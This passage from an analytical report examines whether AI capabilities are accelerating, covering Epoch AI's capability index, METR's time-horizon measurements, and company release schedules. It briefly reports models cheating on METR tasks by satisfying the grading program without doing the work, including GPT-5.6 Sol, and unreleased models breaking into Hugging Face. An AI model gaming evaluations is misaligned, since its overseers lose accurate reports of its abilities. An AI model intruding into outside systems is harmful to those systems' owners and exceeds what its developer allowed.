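The formula also shows how a test's useful life compares with the time it takes to build. If a test is useful while the best score is between 10% and 90%, a steep one like ARC-AGI lasts for 21 points of progress and a shallow one like WeirdML for 55. At 14 points a year, that is 18 months for the steep test and nearly four years for the shallow one. The steep test's 18 months is close to the 15 months of CORE-Bench and the 22 months of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Humanity's First Exam took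 five to six months just to get from the choice of questions to publication.

Suppose researchers aim for a best score of 10% and take six months to build a test. At today's pace, the best model would score about 33% on a steep test at publication, and most of the test's useful life would remain. If progress became eight times as fast, the best model would gain 56 points in those six months and would score above 90% at publication even on the shallow test.

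Researchers can write questions that every current model fails. But a test on which every model scores zero separates them no better than one on which every model scores 100%, and researchers have to guess how soon it will become useful. They can also prepare a successor in advance. The Princeton group kept a private set of papers that it planned to use once a system passed 80% on CORE-Bench. This saves time later, but if those papers are about as hard as the public ones, the new test will mainly show whether the high scores were genuine.

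### How an index joins many tests

An index can keep tracking progress after individual tests fill up. The ECI, which Epoch AI introduced in late 2025, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The ECI applies the formula above to every model-test pair at once.

The comparison relies on models that took more than one test. Suppose two tests are both as steep as ARC-AGI, and model A scores 90% on the easier one and 10% on the harder one. The harder test must then be 21 points more difficult. Model B takes only the harder test and scores 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model C takes only the easier test and also scores 50%. B is therefore 21 points ahead of C, although they answered none of the same questions.

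Real scores are noisy, so a computer program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues started with 179 models, 38 tests and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and test. The current version uses 41 tests and a Bayesian method, which yields a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as the model's score, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The method uses only the test scores, not release dates or computing power, so it does not assume that newer models are better.

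Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. To make the points more concrete, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that the logarithm of the horizon rose linearly with the scores (R² = 0.85). Converted to today's scale, their equation implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. At a gain of 14 points a year, the horizon would double in a little under four months, which is close to METR's own figure.

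An index delays the problem of saturation without removing it. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that was too good for nearly all the tests could not be scored, and Epoch AI has to keep adding harder ones. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI added 22 benchmarks to its collection in a little over a month, and seven of the latest 13 are also used in the index. Scores at the top are already less certain than those just below. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leading model in a table that runs to August 2026, the uncertainty interval is 6.4 points wide, which is equivalent to more than five months of progress.

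### Why old scores change

Every score in the index depends on all the others. When a new model takes an old test, its result can change the test's estimated difficulty, and therefore the estimated capability of every other model that took it. New tests cause larger revisions. Most models at first score close to zero on a new test, where the curve is nearly flat, and Ho, Denain and colleagues think the method then probably overestimates the difficulty. As stronger models take the test, the estimate should fall and other scores will shift with it.

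Two Epoch AI tables published about eight months apart show the size of these revisions. Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, scored 119.1 in the earlier table and 122.6 in the later one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in the earlier table but trailed it by 153.1 to 153.3 in the later one. New models, new tests and the Bayesian method may all have contributed to these changes.

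The choice of tests affects how models compare on an index because a single number cannot describe a model completely. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and some do worse on a test of recognizing places in photographs. Adding coding tests to an index would therefore raise Claude models' scores relative to those of other models.

Revisions of this size have little effect on a trend over several years, since the scores of the leading models of 2023 and early 2024 changed by less than half a point. They matter more for recent changes, because the 1.3 points that GPT-5.2 gained between the two tables equal about a month of progress.

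### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 16, 2026) is the most thorough search for an acceleration in these data. It fits eight curves to each of four measures of capability.

| Measure | What it combines | First forecast uses data up to | Faster than one straight line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, back to March 2022 | June 2024 | Yes |
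| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | Software tasks of different lengths | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock competition exam and MathArena | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Machine-learning programming tasks | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI built the last two indices for the study, using the same kind of model as the ECI but with results on individual questions instead of average scores.

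The eight curves range from slow to explosive growth. The simplest is one straight line through all the models. Another uses two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows both a sudden jump and a change of slope. A third allows a single break at whatever date fits best. The others bend upward continuously: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

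A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a rigid one, so a close fit is weak evidence for a curve. Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from the later scores. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again and repeated this until the data ran out. The main criterion, chosen beforehand, was the typical size of the errors over the following six months. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out single models or short periods would change which curve did best, and it counted every curve that beat the best one in at least 5% of these trials as tied with it.

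For three of the four measures, two separate lines gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the continuously bending curves predicted almost as well, so the study could not determine the exact growth rate. It is also unclear whether progress sped up once and has stopped accelerating, as the two lines imply, or will accelerate further, as the curves imply, which matters a great deal for any warning.

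WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break with confidence. Epoch AI suspects that the acceleration may be narrower than the headline suggests. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up.

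The frequency of releases can distort such a comparison. Suppose capability inside the companies grows steadily by 14 points a year. The best public score is on average 3.5 points behind if a record-setting model comes out every six months, and 0.6 points behind if one comes out every month. If companies switched from six-monthly to monthly releases, the public record would rise by about 17 points that year, although the underlying pace was unchanged. Epoch AI warns of this effect and prepared the data in four ways, one of which draws a straight line from each record to the next instead of keeping the score flat between them. Its main conclusions were the same in all four.

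### From the break to the first report

Ho, Denain and colleagues published the first account of the speed-up on this scale in December 2025. They fitted a line with one break to the leading models' scores and placed the break in April 2024, after which scores grew 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress went from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. The first report came 20 months after the estimated break, and the April 2026 study confirmed the speed-up 24 months after the break. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in 20 months and 64-fold in 24.

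The delay contrasts with the results of simulations in the same paper. Ho, Denain and colleagues generated artificial scores in which progress suddenly doubled its pace, and their method detected the change within two to three months. Progress that became four or eight times as fast took nearly as long to detect, possibly because the method needs a few new models first. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. It would not have detected an acceleration in the real data, because the measured speed-up was 1.95-fold and they had set the threshold at twofold.

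The 20-month delay seems to have been roughly half statistical and half due to the index not existing yet. Between April 2024 and August 2025, nine models set a new record, about one every two months, and scores from 2024 have a standard error of about two points. By the formula above for the error of a slope, a rise from 8 to 15 points a year would then take six readings to exceed two standard errors. Six readings take ten months, so an analyst who already had the index could have reported the change around February 2025. This calculation is optimistic for the reasons given earlier.

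The date of the break is uncertain. The fitted break, in April 2024, comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The fitted line can change slope but can't jump, so it has to start climbing early to match a sudden rise, which may be why the break comes before the release. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the corresponding break in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The first report came 15 months after the reasoning models' release in September 2024, and the confirmation came 19 months after it.

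One critic doubts that the speed-up was real. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. So whether a series of scores bends or runs straight depends partly on the scale. The essay also argues that researchers design benchmarks in response to existing models, so the ECI and the time horizon could share the same error. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, which gives the objection some support. But reasoning models were a change in how companies trained models, and three measures moved at about the time they appeared. A real acceleration in mathematics and programming seems more likely than an artefact, but its size is less certain than the figure of 1.95 suggests.

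### A new level is visible before a new slope

A change of level takes much less time to see. When OpenAI released o1-mini on September 12, 2024, the best earlier model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June, with 130 points. On the current scale o1-mini has 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. At the old pace of 8 points a year, that gain would have taken about ten months, but the two releases were twelve weeks apart. If the index had existed then, it could have shown the jump as soon as Epoch AI had test results for o1-mini.

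A new slope takes longer to confirm because one model hardly changes the estimated trend. Todd makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026. Suppose eleven record-setting models came out two months apart, the first ten on a line rising 14 points a year and the last one 5 points above it, more than four months ahead of schedule. The slope of the fitted line would rise by only about 10%. Such a model could be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large training run that the company cannot repeat soon. Measurements of Mythos also differed, with outside estimates putting it on trend on the ECI and Anthropic's own version of the index showing six months of progress in two.

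If Epoch AI adds a model within a month of its release, the delay matters little at today's pace. The best models gain 1.2 points a month, much less than the uncertainty in the newest model's score (about ±3 points). At eight times the pace, they would gain more than 9 points a month, equivalent to about two doublings of the time horizon, and the delay would matter more than the measurement error.

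## METR's time-horizon measurements

METR measures AI systems by the length of the jobs they can do, a unit that people can picture, unlike points on the ECI. It has usually published a figure within weeks of a model's release, far sooner than anyone publishes a new estimate of algorithmic progress. But in 2026 METR's tasks became too easy for the best models, and its newest figures were too uncertain to show whether the pace of progress had changed.

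### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the time-horizon method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. People typically made about four attempts at each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded.

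METR staff then choose a scaffold, adjust it on a few practice tasks, and start six independent runs of the model on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model cheated by satisfying the grading program without doing the task, and several people review the suspicious ones. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but with breakdowns, repairs and reviews, the process takes at least one to two weeks.

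The last step fits a curve to the results. It assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, and β determines how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p = 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h · (1/4)^(1/β).

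Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That implies a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model's predicted chance of success on a 24-hour task is still 40%.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information,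 and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks there are near that length.

### When the doubling time changed

METR's first chart showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The latest models suggested a doubling time of three to five months, but there were only a few of them. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He thought progress had become perhaps 50% faster.

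In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 131 days (interval 107 to 161) with the new task set and 165 days (interval 129 to 211) with the old one. The long-run figure of 196 days falls inside the old interval but outside the new one, so this was the first of METR's estimates to separate the recent trend clearly from the long-run one.

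The doubling time fitted over all years stayed at 196 days. METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because their scaffolds would have needed major changes, so it combined the old horizons for these models with the new ones for the others. A reader who followed only this headline figure would have seen no acceleration.

Much of the change since 2023 came from the new tasks, not from new models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty than the old ones.

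The faster trend was confirmed about ten months after the first hint of it. How long it had run by then depends on when it started. If it started in January 2023, METR's cutoff for the data, it had lasted 37 months, or 8.6 doublings at 131 days each, but that cutoff was only a convenient date. If it started in October 2024, as Epoch AI later estimated, it had lasted about 15 months. That is 3.6 doublings at 131 days each, or 5.3 at the 89 days METR found for models since 2024.

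The delay affected forecasts. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case the recent pace was faster. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which already had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra concluded in March that her software engineering forecasts had been much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

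### From release to published figure

The table compares release dates with the dates in METR's log of updates. The horizons and intervals are the ones METR calculated with the tasks and method in use at the time, before later corrections.

| Model | Released | METR's figure | Gap (days) | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
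| OpenAI o3 | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8–2.8 | 3.4 |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | July 20, 2025 | 11 | 1.8 | 0.8–3.9 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 6, 2025 | −1 | 2.3 | 1.1–4.7 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.4–6.9 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 25 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 | 12 |
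| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | February 4, 2026 | 55 | 6.6 | 3.3–17.5 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 15 | 14.5 | 6–98 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 (limited) | May 8, 2026 | 31 | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | 6.5 |

The median gap between a model's release and METR's publication of its time horizon is 13 days. The three OpenAI models with no delay are ones METR could test before release. For the others, it had to wait for access, then do one to two weeks of work, and sometimes finish other models first. GPT-5.2 had been out for eight weeks when METR published its horizon, which was then the record. The next day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which roughly doubled the record. METR published the horizon of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which never held the record, 77 days after its release.

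METR says that limited capacity may delay a measurement or make it skip a model, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time-horizon measurement. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, so the models it skips are not a random sample.

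If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it grows by about 9% over a 13-day gap, which is negligible beside the intervals in the table. Longer gaps matter more. METR's chart gained no new point in the 196 days between Mythos Preview on May 8 and the next version on November 20. In that time the horizon would have grown 3.4-fold at the recent pace, and about 87-fold if it had doubled every month.

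### Running out of long tasks

The main reason for that silence was a shortage of long tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. When a model completes nearly every task, including the longest ones, many different horizons fit the results about equally well.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's first task set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the newest models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's measured time horizon considerably. Most of those 14 tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs, which AI companies also train their models to do.

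METR responded in Time Horizon 1.1 by raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, but the interval was wide again for the next model. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98, and later revised this to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The revised interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about a year of progress.

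For Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, because only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. The interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't make the measurement better. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its own tasks, so the samples can't include tasks harder than those in the set. On the day it published the figure, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

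*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of tasks to estimate how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The available tasks were too short for GPT-6 Astra, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary sets of questions lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail all of them, lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes.

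Cheating has an even larger effect. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. The highest and lowest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 17 months of progress at the recent pace. Without a settled rule for scoring cheating, a reader could not tell whether progress had accelerated a lot or not at all.

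### How the statistical model affects the result

In March 2026 METR published a note on how much its statistical choices matter, after correcting a mistake earlier that month. The fitting program had included a small penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow and so raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which accounts for the change in Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12.

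The note then reports tests of other choices, mostly on Opus 4.6, because its horizon is closest to the end of the task set. One problem is that the curve's shape predicts that a strong model will practically never fail a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. Changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

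A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the researcher found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5% to 10%.

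The researcher was least sure about errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks on such a list probably rank so high partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the best models' horizons. To gauge the effect, the researcher added increasing amounts of random error to the task lengths and extended the resulting trend in the horizon back to zero error. With METR's usual type of curve, this suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25% to 40% lower, at 7 hours 38 minutes in the version METR now uses. But the method is rough, and the researcher could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

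These errors affect the trend as well as the level, because they are largest for the newest models. The measured horizon rose from about two hours for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 115 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes and the one for o3 is right, the doubling time is 154 days. A line fitted to many models would change less, but detecting a recent change of pace depends on the last few points.

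Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion. Using METR's data on 26 models, they estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time almost everywhere, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

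Several models from 2023 and 2024 had horizons in this flat stretch, which could have made progress look faster than it was. But that doesn't make the growth an illusion. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's chart.

### The update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published the next version of METR's time-horizon measurements on November 20, 2026. It adds tasks much longer than the old ones, and others that are open-ended and require judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days METR found in January.

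There is no sign of further acceleration in the new figure, though a moderate one could easily be missed. A 40-hour horizon is 7.5 times Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours on the January tasks. If the two task sets are comparable, the horizon doubled 2.9 times in the twelve months between Opus 4.5's release and the update, or about every four months. But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so an error in the length of the longest tasks would directly change this result.

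The new set also tests work that a program cannot grade. In one test, models designed AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none useful. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

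These tests matter for AI R&D automation because much research consists of choices that nobody can check quickly, such as which direction to pursue. Training that rewards checkable answers helps less with such choices, so the horizon could keep doubling while the skills that limit automated research improve at a different pace. So far nobody can measure how fast those skills are improving, because METR has few judgment tasks and ratings such as "borderline above the bar" don't yield a doubling time. Researchers can use the ratings to tell whether models have improved in a year, but not whether the improvement is speeding up.

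Nine days after the update, ErnestScribbler posted the outside reanalysis mentioned at the start, whose main result was a stable doubling time. It also accounted for people who tried a task and failed. METR bases its task lengths only on successful attempts, so it may leave out people who would have needed longer. Including the failures lengthens the task estimates and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This correction is about as large as the March one for errors in task lengths but goes in the opposite direction, which is a good reason not to treat METR's figures as simply too high or too low.

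### Can new tasks stay ahead of the models?

METR released the first three versions of its task set about ten months apart. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about sevenfold in ten months, so a new set needs plenty of tasks about seven times as long as the best model's horizon at the start to last until its replacement. Time Horizon 1.1 was reliable only up to 16 hours, about three times the 5.3-hour horizon of the best model measured at the time. It lasted less than three months, until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

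Sevenfold headroom above a 40-hour horizon means tasks of about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. If METR again wanted 31 long tasks and four human attempts at each, the attempts would take nearly 35,000 hours, or about 17 working years. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the last version, and it would have to time them on a much larger share of tasks that are many times as long.

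More money could pay for more people working side by side, but it could not make one person finish a seven-week task in a week. This sets a limit. Suppose a person works 167 hours a month, the horizon is H hours and it doubles every T months. A task k times as long as the horizon takes kH/167 months to time, and the models catch up with it after T · log₂ k months. Timing finishes first only if

H < 167 · T · (log₂ k) / k

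The right-hand side is largest when k is about 2.7, where it equals roughly 89 · T. At the recent pace, the limit is about 320 hours, or eight working weeks. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach that limit in about eleven months. After that, it would pass the length of any task before the first person finished it. If the horizon doubled every month, the limit would be 89 hours, and the horizon would reach it in about five weeks. In practice the problem would come sooner, because writing and testing the tasks also takes time.

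Estimating task lengths avoids this limit, but it introduces errors that no one can check against real attempts. *BRIDGE (2026)* aims to make these estimates more systematic. It calculates each task's difficulty from AI models' results on many benchmarks, then uses METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human hours. This method can assign times to tasks that no person has attempted, including those in existing benchmarks for software repair and machine learning.

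The method is weakest for long tasks, where METR needs it. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 was longer than 30 hours, so using the conversion for longer tasks would extend a line beyond its data. Nguyen and Fithian note that there is no reason in advance to expect the line to stay straight, and they think it would be difficult to extend the measurement past 30 hours at all.

METR can therefore probably write longer tasks fast enough to keep publishing horizons, as the November version suggests, but it is unlikely to keep timing people on them. The horizons would increasingly depend on estimates of how long the tasks would take a person, which nobody has time to test before newer models come out.

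### How much weight the figures can bear

METR advises treating individual horizons as approximate. The March note concludes that reasonable changes to the analysis usually leave a horizon inside its published interval, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of statistical method. The researcher estimates that uncertainty about the tasks alone often amounts to a factor of two in either direction. At the recent pace, horizons double every 3.6 months, so a well-measured horizon still shows fairly closely how far along the trend a model is. Cotra said that she did not take Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally, but she still changed her forecast because of it.

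Time horizons are a less certain guide to how models perform at real work. METR compares the people it times on its tasks to new employees or freelancers, who start with no knowledge of a project. Someone already familiar with the work would often be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. Models performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on tasks without such checks to remain difficult to establish.

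## Release intervals and models that are not released

METR usually has to wait for a company to release a model before it can measure the model's time horizon, and nearly everyone else who tests AI systems has to wait too. Outside testers reach models through the company's public interface, which doesn't offer the models that only employees use. Kinniment and colleagues used public models for METR's November 2026 update. The companies' release dates therefore determine how often outsiders can take a new measurement.

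Early access changes this only partly, because a company usually grants it for a release it has already planned. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which went into the system card, the document on abilities and risks that a company publishes with a new model. Early access let readers see METR's opinion at release instead of later, but not before the release.

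### A new model about every two months

The table lists each model that was its company's strongest when it came out. It leaves out cheaper models and later variants of the same model. The dates for GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5.1 are when METR published its pre-release evaluations, so they may be slightly off.

| Anthropic | Days since previous | OpenAI | Days since previous | Google | Days since previous |
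|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, August 5, 2025 | – | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 17, 2025 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5, September 29 | 55 | GPT-5.1, November 12 | 97 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18 | 154 |
| Opus 4.5, November 24 | 56 | GPT-5.2, December 11 | 29 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | about 90 |
| Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 5, 2026 | 56 | Gemini 4, later in 2026 | – |
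| Mythos Preview, April 7 (limited access) | 61 | GPT-5.4, March 5 | 28 | | |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | 55–84 | GPT-5.5, April 23 | 49 | | |
| Mythos 5.1, about September 1 | 63–92 | GPT-5.6, about June 26 | 64 | | |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 9 | 69 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, by November | – | | |

Anthropic's median release interval is between 61 and 69 days, depending on the day in June when Fable 5 came out. OpenAI's is 52 days up to GPT-5.6, and at most 60 with the two later models included. The first two intervals between Google's Pro models were five and three months, for a median of about four.

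From mid-2024 to August 2025, the median interval between releases was about three and a half months at Anthropic and nearly four at OpenAI. It has roughly halved since, with most of the change in the second half of 2025. Anthropic has, if anything, slowed down since then, with its first four intervals in the table averaging 61 days and its last three 72. Many people remember the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as very short, but they are longer than the median. Anthropic's interval looks shorter to someone who follows only the Opus line, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both came out within four months of Opus 4.6, but by then Mythos Preview was stronger than either.

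More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, as the benchmark indices showed, but the effect here is small. Shortening the interval between releases from four months to two produces a one-time gain of one month in apparent progress.

Together the three companies released twenty of these models in the sixteen months from August 2025, or one about every three and a half weeks. An index of the whole field therefore gets new data much more often than an index of a single company. But if AI systems speed up AI research, the acceleration will probably begin inside one company, and the other companies' releases will partly hide it in the field-wide index.

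If capability doubles every eight months, it grows about 1.2-fold over a two-month release interval. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 1.4-fold. Both steps are within the usual error of a time horizon, about half a doubling, so more frequent releases would help little. If capability doubled every two months, it would grow twofold between releases, and if it doubled every month, it would grow fourfold. At either rate, the wait for the next model would hide more progress than measurement error does. With Google's four-month interval and a one-month doubling time, each new model would be 16 times as capable as the last.

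Even at today's pace, a single company releases barely enough models to show a change in the doubling time. In the earlier calculation, it took seven measurements, two months apart, to detect a fall from seven months to four. Anthropic has released eight of its strongest models since August 2025, which is just enough if someone measures all eight the same way.

### Months inside the company

Employees use a model before the public does, so it is no longer new when outsiders first test it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Anthropic gave selected organizations access on April 7, METR published a time horizon on May 8, and the public first got a model of that class, Fable 5, in June. That was at least two months after METR's test, and perhaps nearly four.

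More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Sometimes the first public evidence of such a model is something it has done. Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These events make it obvious that a model is strong, but not how many doublings it is ahead of the public models, which someone tracking the pace needs to know. Counting unreleased models can also change the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the case for an acceleration at Anthropic is much weaker if one counts only its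 public models.

Suppose employees use each model for four months before its release, and capability doubles every two months. When outsiders first test a model, the company's newest internal model is about four times as capable. The gap then widens until the next public result. If releases are two months apart and METR publishes each model's time horizon 13 days after release, its median delay, the latest public figure is up to 6.4 months behind the company's newest internal model, or about 3.2 doublings.

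| Doubling time | Growth between releases (2 months) | Growth during internal use (4 months) | Growth missed just before the next result (6.4 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 4 months | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| 1 month | 4-fold | 16-fold | 86-fold |

The four months are an assumption, and the real figure varies from model to model. This matters more than it may seem. A constant internal delay shifts the public trend to a later date but leaves its slope alone, so outsiders still see the right pace. A growing delay lowers the slope. If the delay lengthens by g months every month, then

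apparent pace = true pace × (1 − g)

If progress inside a company became twice as fast while its release delay began growing by half a month every month, the public trend would not change. After a year the delay would be six months longer, but the release record alone would not show the acceleration.

A rapid acceleration could itself lengthen the delay before a model's release, because a company may want to do more safety work on a stronger model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases.

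### When a company stops releasing

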